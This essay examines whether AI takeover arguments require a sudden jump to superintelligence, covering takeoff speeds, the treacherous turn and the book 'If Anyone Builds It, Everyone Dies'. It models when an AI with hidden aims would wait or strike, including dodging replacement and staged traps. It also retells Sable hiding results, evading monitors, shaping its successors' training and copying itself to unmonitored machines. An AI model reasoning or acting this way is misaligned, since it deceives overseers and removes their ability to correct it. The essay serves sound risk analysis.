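# Do AI takeover arguments need a sudden jump to superintelligence, and could a change in training or inference produce one?

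## The takeover argument and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. Writers on the subject usually mean a takeover by a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. Most of their arguments depend on a takeover threshold, the level of capability above which an attempt would probably succeed. If a system below the threshold made an attempt, it would probably fail, and people would shut it down or retrain it. The threshold depends on human defences as well as on the AI, so good computer security and close monitoring raise it, and careless deployment lowers it.

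Critics reply that these arguments rest on an undefended assumption of a sudden leap from today's systems to superintelligence. Whether this criticism is fair depends on which step of the argument needs a leap and on what "sudden" means.

### The argument in five steps

1. AI systems acquire aims that nobody chose. Developers reward good behaviour, but more than one aim can produce the same behaviour.
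2. Nearly any aim is easier to achieve with more power, such as money, computers and protection from being switched off.
3. A weak system with an unwanted aim gains by behaving well, because people would correct or shut down a system that revealed it.
4. A system strong enough to win no longer needs human approval and can pursue its aim openly.
5. Good behaviour while a system is weak is therefore poor evidence about what it will do once it is strong.

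Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, set out the theses behind the first two steps. One is that minds can have almost any preferences, however capable they are. If a machine could work out how many paperclips each possible action would lead to, connecting it to something that acts on its answers would create an agent that pursues paperclips as skilfully as the machine predicts them. This shows that a highly capable mind with a pointless aim is possible, but not that any real method of building AI would produce one. Another thesis is that human values are too intricate for an instruction like "make people happy" to capture. This gives a reason to think developers could miss their target, but how often training goes wrong in this way is a question for experiment.

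The second step is better supported. Matter, energy and intelligence help with most goals, and so does preventing anyone from changing the goal. A system could come into conflict with people over resources without being hostile to them.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a worked example of steps three and four in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In it, an AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months. It suspects that it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon capable of this, so its best plan is to lie low for a year. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised these ideas, called an AI's switch from behaving well to openly pursuing its hidden aims the "treacherous turn".

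The AI in Alexander's example improves at a steady rate, and none of the five steps includes a claim about speed. A sudden jump would still matter, because people would lose the chance to study systems that are nearly strong enough to take over, and to act on what they learned.

### Training, inference and compute

Proposed causes of a sudden jump include a new training method, much more computation at inference, and AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

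Training is the process that sets a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers give the model text to imitate or tasks to attempt. After each batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights based on the model's errors or scores.

Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. The model's weights stay the same during inference, but it can use more or less computation on a question.

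Compute is the amount of computation used, or the hardware that supplies it. Extra machines help most with work that can be split into parts and done at the same time, and less where each step has to wait for the one before. A developer can raise the compute available for inference in an afternoon by renting more machines, without training a new model.

### Speed and continuity

Researchers call the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger "takeoff", and they describe it as fast or slow, smooth or abrupt. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of a textbook on AI safety, distinguishes speed from continuity, which these words tend to blur. Speed refers to how long the rise takes, and continuity to whether it passes through the levels in between, along a trend that people could have extended in advance. A fast or slow takeoff can be either continuous or discontinuous.

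- **Slow and continuous.** The language model GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3 at reasoning and coding, but the improvement took several years and many small advances.
- **Fast and continuous.** The researcher Tom Davidson forecast about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point and still no place to ski.
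- **Slow and discontinuous.** Imagine that AI stalls for fifteen years, that one discovery then lifts every system well above its old level, and that another long stall follows.
- **Fast and discontinuous.** Imagine a program that can't plan a week's work on Monday and can outplan its makers by Friday, with no half-competent version on the days between.

Speed determines how much time people have to respond. At present, when somebody finds a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model to break its rules, the developer can fix it in the next version. CeSIA points out that if capabilities rose fast enough, the fixes might have to be in place beforehand. Continuity matters more for whether tests are informative, since a safety measure that works on one system is more likely to work on the next if the two differ only a little.

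For takeover arguments, a jump is a gain in capability so large and quick that people cannot test and respond to the levels in between. A discontinuity of that size would count, and so would a continuous rise that spent an hour at each level. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), Yudkowsky grants that an AI able to hide 95% of the meaning of its actions will come before one able to hide its actions completely, but adds that it may come only two hours before. Such progress would be continuous but leave people no time to respond. Gradual progress passes through the intermediate levels over months or decades.

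One system's dominance also doesn't prove that a jump took place. *How far can AI jump* notes that a machine could overtake everyone else through a single large advance or by growing slightly faster than they do over a longer period.

### Three things that can be sudden

People who distinguish speed from continuity can still disagree because some are looking at the underlying ability of AI systems, some at their success at a particular task, and others at their effect on the world.

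Technology that improves in small steps can still succeed at a task suddenly, because many tasks require something like a minimum level of performance. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gives two examples from DeepMind. By his account, its Go-playing program AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in computer Go. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. Alexander makes the same point with invented numbers on Astral Codex Ten. If an AI's effective IQ triples every year, going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society.

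Effects on the world can also lag behind ability. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little if approval and manufacture take much longer. AI may therefore keep improving with little effect until some system can get around such obstacles.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by how fast physical technology advances. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI can't speed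 up its own progress that much until machines also do the physical work of making chips and equipment, and the transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the danger expect no takeoff at all. Her fast scenario is compatible with AI ability that grows rapidly but smoothly throughout, and it would seem sudden only to people outside the AI companies.

The timing of a takeover would depend partly on when an AI system chose to act, so an attempt could come suddenly even if scores on ability tests had risen smoothly. The possibility of a sudden attempt is therefore not evidence that ability itself will jump.

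### Where the assumption of a jump came from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good, imagines a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The paragraph that makes this argument gives no timescale. It also begins with a machine already far above human level, which leaves open how quickly anyone would reach that level.

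In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI rewriting its own methods of thought would either run out of improvements or "go FOOM", his term for explosive growth. Steady growth between these extremes would need returns that diminish at just the right rate, which he thought unlikely. One reader objected that the growth rate in his equation can take any value, so the mathematics doesn't separate slow cases from fast ones. Besides self-improvement, Yudkowsky thought an AI might suddenly acquire more computing power, by renting it or by breaking into poorly defended machines. He noted that ancestral human brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He also thought that a new insight might make a sudden jump possible on computers that were already fast enough.

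The economist Robin Hanson was the leading critic. He and Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog in late 2008, in posts that include Yudkowsky's *The Mechanics of Disagreement* (2008). Hanson took the claim to be that a single AI could go from unimportant to world-beating in about a week, which he put at some sixty doublings of capability. He replied that growth normally depends on dozens of factors that improve together, and that a loop between two of them would have to be very strong to overcome the drag from all the others. Yudkowsky answered the next day that the argument did not require a week, and that a rise lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". So one of the best-known defenders of a jump was already saying in 2008 that the danger did not depend on the most extreme speed, although two years is still quick for governments.

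Hanson doubted that the jump would happen in one place as much as he doubted that it would be fast. In a live debate in 2011, Yudkowsky used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", for the scenario he tended to picture, in which a small team has a few deep insights and builds an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson answered that innovation comes from many people and firms who copy and depend on one another, and that isolated groups don't out-invent the rest of the world. He expected many projects to contribute to progress. He still gave the basement scenario a small chance, large enough that he thought some people should work on it.

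In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky described outcomes ranging from improvements that fizzle, through growth at a pace people could partly follow, to an explosion. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. As the physicists withdrew a control rod in stages, the reaction rose and levelled off each time, until one further pull made it double every two minutes. The physicists had calculated in advance where that point lay. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understands intelligence well enough to make the same calculation for AI. The time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds", and he was very unsure what signs of competence the AI would give along the way. He took the possibility of seconds seriously because a processor performs billions of steps per second, while a neuron needs at least a millisecond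 to recover after firing.

Bostrom's book followed a year later. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* groups it with Yudkowsky's 2008 writing as arguing that a fast leap is possible, which is a weaker claim than the one critics often attack. In its account, both illustrate this possibility with stories in which an AI rapidly gains a dominant position.

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that AI would improve quickly but continuously. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first, and that an AI slightly short of incredible would already transform the world. He predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this "slow takeoff", but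 the name is misleading, since CeSIA likens it to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. He gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky replied in the 2021 exchange that a precursor with 95% of the technology could have far less than 95% of the impact. If Christiano is right, though, the takeover threshold rises, because the first system with superhuman abilities would face defenders with AI almost as strong. People would also have a few years to examine powerful but beatable systems. How much they learned would depend on whether a system with hidden aims revealed them during those years.

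## Why an AI with hidden aims would wait, and when it would act

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom begins his account of the treacherous turn with a period in which AI really does get safer. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators trace both accidents to the software's errors of judgement. Engineers make the software smarter, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a more general system and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't affect anything outside. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so the researchers let it out, with disastrous results.

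The people in this story sensibly infer from what they have seen that smarter systems are safer, since weak systems do harm mostly by mistake and smarter ones make fewer mistakes. But a strong system with hidden aims can also do harm on purpose, and more intelligence makes it better at that. When the AI turns on people, Bostrom writes, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and starts to remake the world to suit its own values.

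An AI could turn against people without a long period of deception first. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by being helpful and pleasant and by making money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal never changed, and before then it had no plot for anyone to discover. It acts on the idea if it can already overpower everyone, and otherwise may hide the idea until it can.

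### Waiting as a gamble

A system that does have a plan must choose when to carry it out. Let q be the chance that open action succeeds now, and q′ the chance at the next opportunity. Let h be the chance that the developers replace or retrain the system in between. Suppose that success is worth 1 to the system and that everything else, including a failed attempt, is worth 0. Acting now is then worth q. Waiting is worth q′ × (1 − h), because the system has to survive until the next opportunity to benefit from the better odds. It waits if

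q′ × (1 − h) > q.

| Chance now (q) | Chance next time (q′) | Risk of replacement (h) | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 7% | Wait |
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 63% | Act |
| 5% | 10% | 60% | 4% | Act |

If a system faces a 30% risk of replacement (h) while it waits, and its chance of success (q) is about to double from 5% to 10%, it does better to wait. Once its chance reaches 80%, it does better to act, even though that chance is still rising. Waiting can never give it more than a 1 − h chance of success, which here is 70%, so no improvement could justify a delay once q is above that level.

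If the risk of replacement is 60%, the weak system acts at once and fails 19 times in 20. Such a failure would be about the best warning people could get, because it would expose a hidden aim in a system too weak to win. Developers who replace their models often, without passing on the old model's aims, therefore give a system with hidden aims a reason to act while it is still weak.

A jump would remove most of these warnings. Suppose an upgrade will raise a system's chance of taking over from 5% to 95%. Even with a 60% risk that its aims don't survive the upgrade, waiting gives it a 38% chance of a takeover that serves those aims, compared with 5% if it acts now, so a system that foresees the jump waits. One that doesn't foresee it might still try at 5% and fail, which would warn people. But if systems before the jump are too weak to plan any attempt, the first attempt people see could be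 the one that succeeds.

A far-sighted system might also wait for a gain that is two steps away. Suppose its chance of success will go from 5% to 10% and then to 40%, and h is 60% each time. Waiting once gives it a 4% chance overall, which is worse than the 5% from acting now, but waiting twice gives it 6.4%. A system that expects a jump can therefore stay quiet for some time before the jump arrives.

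The risk of replacement also gives an AI no reason to act early if it doesn't mind being replaced. Bostrom describes an AI that expects its programmers, if they terminate it, to build a successor with similar goals. If that successor would have the same 10% chance, waiting is worth the full 10% whatever h is, and the early failure in the last row of the table never happens. Bostrom adds that such an AI might malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it trust their next design more. Frequent replacement therefore exposes hidden aims only if each new model's aims are largely independent of the last one's, which developers can't count on if they reuse a flawed training method.

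For a while, cooperation may also get the system more than an attempted takeover would. According to *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum entry, a weak agent may prefer to coordinate and trade with others, but past some level of capability it can get more by other means. Suppose that continued cooperation would be worth 20% as much to the system as a takeover. With h at 60%, waiting is now worth 8% instead of 4%, so the system with a 5% chance of success no longer attempts a takeover. This helps people if they can keep its chance of success below 20% for good. Otherwise it only delays the attempt, and people lose the warning that an early attempt would probably have given them.

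These calculations all assume that the system knows its chances of success. A system that overestimates them will act too soon. If many systems with hidden aims made separate estimates, the first to act would probably be one of the most overconfident, and it would probably fail, which would warn people. But copies of a single model would tend to share their errors, so a thousand copies might give little more warning than one.

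Developers could also stage false opportunities and see which systems take them. If half of all apparent opportunities are false and a system can't tell which, both sides of the inequality halve and its choice stays the same, so the traps would catch systems without deterring them. But the traps would be hard to build. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum question that collects critics' objections to the takeover argument, doubted that anyone could fake a chance to take over the world well enough to fool the AI being tested.

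### How steady progress can cross a threshold quickly

The decision to wait depends on how fast q rises, and q can rise much faster than the ability behind it. Chess gives a familiar example. The Elo system assigns each player a rating, and the gap between two ratings determines the expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player rated d points above an opponent,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

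A player rated 382 points below an opponent has an expected score of 10%, and a player rated 382 points above has one of 90%. To go from one to the other, a player must gain about 763 points, which takes about 15 years at a steady 50 points a year and 18 months at a steady 500.

Andy Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic, has used chess to argue that steady progress can lead to computers suddenly matching humans. He says chess programs gained 50 Elo points a year for 40 years, and that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 but lose 90% ten years later. These figures are not quite consistent, because a gain of 500 points in ten years would raise the computer's expected score only from 10% to about 66%. Reaching 90% would take about 76 points a year, or more if draws, which are common between strong players, don't count toward the 90%.

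Some people who worry about takeover argue that what matters is whether an AI can outwit humanity, and that this could change from "sometimes" to "reliably" within a short time even if its intelligence rose by the same amount every day. Yudkowsky took a similar position in a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, arguing that systems often contain threshold functions as well as smooth ones, and that people imagine one smooth curve only because they don't yet know the details. However, people can fill in for whatever skills an AI still lacks, which would make its effect on the world more gradual.

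The chess curve shows that an AI's chance of a successful takeover could rise quickly, but we can't use it to estimate how quickly because nobody has a rating scale for takeover. Chess also has fixed rules and human opponents who improve very little, while people defending themselves against AI would have AI of their own. If an attacking system gained 500 points a year and the defenders gained 400, the gap would widen by only 100 points a year, and the attacker's chance of success would take more than seven and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%.

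This net rate also determines when a system with hidden aims would show them. Suppose that it gets an opportunity every six months, with a 30% risk of replacement in between, and that its chance of success follows the chess curve. Each period multiplies its odds by g = 10^(gain/400), where the gain is the number of points it adds on its opponents. It then does best to wait as long as

q < 1 − h × g/(g − 1).

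At 500 points a year, or 250 per period, g is about 4.2 and the system waits until its chance of success reaches 61%. With a jump of unlimited size, it would wait until 70%. Below about 124 points a year, waiting is never worthwhile, so the system acts at once, however low its chance of success. On these assumptions, fast but perfectly smooth progress leads to nearly the same long period without attempts as a jump does, while slow progress leads to early failed attempts.

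A takeover would probably also require several abilities at once. People who expect gradual progress to lead to sudden danger mention an AI's ability to copy itself onto outside computers, design viruses, persuade people and do AI research. They argue that these abilities all depend on general intelligence and so should arrive close together. If one lags behind, the others will be very strong by the time it arrives.

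Arithmetic partly supports these writers. Suppose a plan has four independent steps, all four must work, and each improves along the chess curve at the same rate. The plan's chance of success then rises from 10% to 90% over 586 points instead of 763, or in 14 months at 500 points a year. But when the whole plan has a 10% chance, each step already works 56% of the time. People would have seen each ability work more often than not, if they had thought to test for it and the system had done its best on the tests. The same writers reply that there may be dangerous abilities nobody is tracking. That is possible, but it is a concern about what people measure, and a slow crossing would give them more time to notice what they had missed.

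### One critical try

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, makes the best-known recent case for expecting an AI takeover. They call "the gap between before and after" the central difficulty in aligning a superintelligence, which means giving it the aims its developers intend. Before the gap, AI systems are too weak to take over, so people can learn from their mistakes. The first critical try comes when anyone first runs a system able to take over, because a failure of alignment would then be fatal and there would be no chance to correct it.

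*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who thinks that this assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligence and everything below it. Yudkowsky denies that gradual progress would remove the problem. In a story he uses to explain why, a city is raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. The keepers can learn from the harmless baby, but those lessons have to work the first time they are applied to an adult that can defeat the city's army. This is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade. Having a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't help either, because at some point the dragons together become able to destroy the city.

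Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, accepted that moving from the safe situation to the dangerous one always carries some risk. But he objected that Yudkowsky's argument needs the much stronger claim that lessons from the first will probably fail in the second. Two situations can differ and still be alike in the respects that matter, which is why a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

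That comparison is weaker than it looks for a system that already has hidden aims, because the ability to win gives the system a new reason to behave differently, and Australia does not give a machine such a reason. The comparison holds up well for a system without hidden aims, which has none to start pursuing when it becomes more capable. The dragon story shows that there is a critical try, but not how likely people are to fail it.

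Shlegeris's second reply is more useful. He distinguishes the level of capability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they could win, and sees no strong reason why the two should be close. Individual humans are clever enough to plot but generally can't overpower humanity. If AIs start plotting well below the level needed to win, developers can study the behavior and test remedies in systems that are less capable than the developers at most things. If AIs start plotting only far above the level at which they outperform people at everything, developers will already have had very capable, honest assistants to help them prepare.

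Trial and error is harder when an AI hides its plans, because a fix that makes the AI better at hiding them can look like a fix that works. Shlegeris acknowledges that trial and error may fail, but gives it a reasonable chance of success. Speed also matters, because two levels that are far apart in capability could be only weeks apart if progress were fast enough.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but disagrees that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He says Yudkowsky often slides from one claim to the other. Most critics now use Christiano's distinction between the two claims, and the philosopher William MacAskill builds on it. In MacAskill's view, people would first align a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next, and so on, with more AI labour available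 at every stage. He therefore thinks the question should not be whether humans can align a strong superintelligence.

Max Harms, who defends the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, accepts Christiano's distinction but remains pessimistic. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected too late for more than one attempt at deflecting it. Everything people know about spacecraft is relevant, but they still have only one attempt. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that current alignment work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. Harms also points out that weak systems may not think about taking over simply because such thoughts are of no use to them. The first dangerous system might then be the first to put serious effort into scheming, so there would be no earlier plots to study. He treats this as uncertain and doesn't rest his argument on it.

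Critics of the book often compare AI safety with car safety, where engineers make steady improvements and never "solve" the problem. A participant in the forum discussion answered with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Its booster seals got too cold before launch, hot gas escaped, and the shuttle was lost. A system whose design improves step by step can still fail all at once. The example supports the claim that a single failure can be total, but it doesn't show that such a failure is nearly certain.

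### Whether people's responses matter

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, had described an intelligence explosion as essential to its argument. Harms replied that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately built their scenario, about an AI called Sable, around a system that can't improve itself much until after people have lost control. Collier then withdrew her claim, but she still thinks the book's argument needs some radical break between the first dangerous AI and earlier ones, because Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that nothing anyone now plans could work.

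Her main reason is that the takeover threshold also depends on human defences, so no particular IQ makes a system able to take over the world. She thinks there is a very wide range of ability above that of human experts in which AIs could still be unable to win alone, and the outcome would depend on how people responded, including those working with other AIs. She also doubts that intelligence is always the limiting factor. Biologists told her that the engineered organisms in many takeover stories would need repeated experiments that take a long time to set up.

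People's responses could also make a takeover easier. Shlegeris thinks it is plausible that people would cede control, on purpose or not, to AIs much less capable than the superintelligence described in the book.

In his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the claim that if anyone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die. But superintelligence may arrive in a world that has had powerful AI for years, with researchers who are used to seeing it misbehave. To conclude that everyone would die there too, Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that none of these differences changes the result. Shlegeris says they believe this but hardly discuss it.

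One reader of the review accepted that the plan was to use early AIs to speed up alignment research, and compared it to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. After thinking about it, the reader called this only "moderately crazy", but still thought that people hearing of the plan should be very worried. Once both sides set the jump aside, their main disagreement is over how much people and early AIs could learn in a few years, and the existence of a threshold doesn't settle that.

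### Many systems acting together

Most of the argument so far concerns a single AI, but a group of AIs could take over even if none of them could do so alone. Yudkowsky and Soares, in a passage quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, say that they could have told a story with thousands of superhuman AIs in different places, "all waiting against a calculated day" on which they could switch strategy and win by force. In that case, the q in the decision rule applies to the group as a whole. It can pass the threshold because companies have installed more copies, even if no individual model has improved.

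Companies also have a commercial reason to keep installing AIs with unwanted aims. An AI that can't yet win will mostly follow instructions, so its owner can earn money from it. Each company that adds more such systems keeps the revenue and raises the shared risk only slightly. People might go on installing them even knowing that many had unwanted aims, until the systems were together strong enough to win, and nobody could have calculated that point beforehand. Failed attempts by individual systems would give some warning, though each system would have less reason to try alone if it expected others to join it later.

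Sceptics in the discussion under *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* think that all AIs are less likely to scheme together than one is to scheme alone. The systems would have to agree on a time and a division of the gains without people overhearing, and any of them could report the rest. If a plot needed 100 systems and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the plot would stay secret only 37% of the time. But copies of one model are far from independent. They have the same aims and would tend to reach the same decision from the same facts, perhaps without communicating. A world with several differently trained AIs is therefore safer than one with many copies of the same AI, unless the training methods all go wrong in the same way. If at least one powerful AI is on people's side, it can also help them contain the others.

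### What the argument needs if there is no jump

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and whether to slow progress down to prevent it. He now doubts that this is the right discussion. The decision rule supports his doubt, at least for takeover. An intelligence explosion could make an AI's chances of taking over rise faster than its developers replace it or its opponents catch up, but so could ordinary progress if defences were poor enough.

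The argument goes through without a jump if five conditions hold:

1. Training leaves a system, or a group of systems, with hidden aims, and the methods that people developed on weaker systems fail to remove them.
2. Taking over would serve those aims better than continued cooperation would.
3. The aims stay hidden until an attempt has good odds. Either the chance of success keeps growing by more than a factor of 1/(1 − h) between opportunities while it is low, or the system expects successors that share its aims.
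4. People do not find the aims by other means, or they find them and go on running such systems.
5. The AI side gains on human defences, including defences run by other AIs, until an attempt would probably succeed.

All five conditions could hold over ten years of smooth progress. Slow progress would, however, give people more chances to break one of them, and breaking any one is enough to stop this route to takeover.

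Because the argument depends on five conditions, it supports serious concern more easily than near-certainty. A critic in the forum discussion observed that every step in such an argument has to be well above 90% likely for the conclusion to be nearly certain. If each of the five conditions had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be 59%. For that overall chance to reach 95%, each condition would need a chance of about 99%.

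## The Sable story and the dispute over its sudden jump

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Much of the dispute over whether Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs a sudden jump has been about this story, because Sable changes a great deal in a single night.

### What happens overnight

In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable, which differs from earlier models in three ways. It has a long-term memory, so it can retain what it learns. It performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law". And it uses latent reasoning, which means it talks in English but thinks mostly in vectors of 16,384 numbers. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, collects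 the book's descriptions of these features in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One description compares Sable on 200,000 processors to 200,000 brains that share their memories, rather than 200,000 people talking to each other.

Galvanic sets Sable to work for 16 hours on a large collection of hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The problems include the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved when the book came out. At a hundred vectors per second on each GPU, Sable gets through more than a trillion vectors. If each vector were worth one English word, the book says, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to match it. That is correct for exactly a trillion vectors, and the full 1.15 trillion would take about 16,400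 years. But nobody knows how many words a vector is worth. Much of the work would also overlap or lead nowhere, so fourteen thousand years of thinking would produce less than fourteen thousand years of progress.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable puts about 13,000 parallel lines of thought on the mathematics and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve how it thinks, both of which its training has rewarded. After an hour, its concepts have changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring, built around its old way of thinking, no longer reliably detects dangerous reasoning. Sable then realises that it could achieve more without Galvanic's restrictions. It proves a few modest theorems. It could also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but it doesn't, because such a famous result would attract attention. To escape supervision, it influences what later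 versions of itself learn. Once customers are running those versions, it gets a copy onto machines that nobody monitors.

### What the night gives Sable

Sable becomes a superintelligence only years after it escapes. It considers improving itself sooner but puts this off, because further training would change its aims and it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. Over the following months it gathers money, computers and human helpers, and it later causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on AI. People have already lost control by the time Sable understands its own mind and starts an accelerating loop of self-improvement, three years after leaving Galvanic.

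Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose this pace on purpose. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe the story as especially slow and easy to understand compared with other plausible stories. They say Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have gone straight from the opening to superintelligence.

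In the story's overnight jump, Sable gains the ability to get past its monitoring and a reason to do so, but it doesn't yet become able to defeat humanity. The first unmonitored copy has about 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of the number that Galvanic used that night. If Sable really improves with more machines, this copy should be less capable than Sable was that night, except for whatever it has learned. Sable becomes able to win through the resources it collects afterwards, and it hides until it has them.

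Galvanic's choices also make the change more sudden. A company whose model improves with more machines could run it on 2,000 GPUs, then on 20,000, and study the results each time before using all 200,000. Small runs might not reveal the danger, because Sable's thinking might change only with the full number of machines, or Sable might hide the change. But parallel scaling doesn't by itself remove the intermediate steps, and nobody in the story stops to study them.

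### Whether parallel scaling rigs the story

In *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander takes the danger seriously, though he puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, and he calls parallel scaling a "deus ex machina". He doesn't find it especially implausible, but he knew of nothing like it. (Companies do run many copies of a model on one problem, but copies that exchange messages are closer to people talking than to brains with a shared memory.) He objects that this one invention turns a story about competing AIs that improve over years into one about a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, this is their real disagreement with everybody else and they should defend it at length. Otherwise, he can't see why they included it except to rig the story's outcome.

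Alexander prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on, in which an AI gradually acquires bad aims during a company's internal testing. The company releases it for the usual commercial reasons, and people hand it control of the economy bit by bit because this makes economic sense. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares find this story too moderate because it gives companies some time to catch AIs that are starting to become dangerous. He has argued with them about this and still doesn't understand why they expect an AI to become frightening too fast for anyone to notice.

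The authors' supplement partly answers Alexander. *Why did you pick this setup?* says the opening was chosen because it is plausible and easy to write, then sketches some alternatives. In one, researchers make a breakthrough in long-term memory or lifelong learning. In another, language models stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the last, there is no breakthrough. AI spreads through the economy, and people patch its misbehaviour as they find it. This mostly works until "some Tuesday that starts out like any other", when the world's AIs pass the point where they would succeed if they acted together. This is close to the kind of story Alexander wanted, and the authors think it ends the same way.

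But they also confirm Alexander's suspicion about what they believe. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* they write that their "best guess" is that at least one important boundary lies between today's AIs and AIs able to develop their own technologies, based largely on the gap between humans and chimpanzees. They also point out that AlphaGo and ChatGPT were each basically alone in their class when they came out, even though competitors had similar systems. They say that their argument doesn't require such a boundary, and that a story without one would be full of distracting detail about factions of AIs. Alexander is right that the story reflects an unusual belief they could have defended more fully, but the gradual version shows that they don't think their conclusion depends on it.

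AI in Context's video version of the story removes both parallel scaling and latent reasoning. Its Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies, and adjusts its own weights. The makers wanted a simpler story and an AI more like current ones, and they suggest that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger. Their version shows that the plot can be told without the invention, but not that the events are likely. Removing latent reasoning also weakens the plot, because developers can monitor an AI more easily when it reasons in words.

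Some of the story's other inventions make a takeover harder than it might really be. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passes on several readers' complaint that Sable has to work hard, and cause a pandemic, before people put it in charge. He thinks that in reality people will probably put an AI in charge without being pushed. Alexander also finds these scenes unnecessary, and thinks the authors are still answering critics from about 2005, who insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI so much control.

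### Whether near-certain doom needs a fast takeoff

In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier objects that the book needs a fast takeoff to show that extinction is nearly inevitable, but never defends the idea, which by her count gets two sentences in the introduction. She defines fast takeoff as rapid, sharp progress from below human level to above it on most or all intellectual tasks. Without it, she thinks, people could learn from earlier systems and would have more than one chance to get alignment right. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there.

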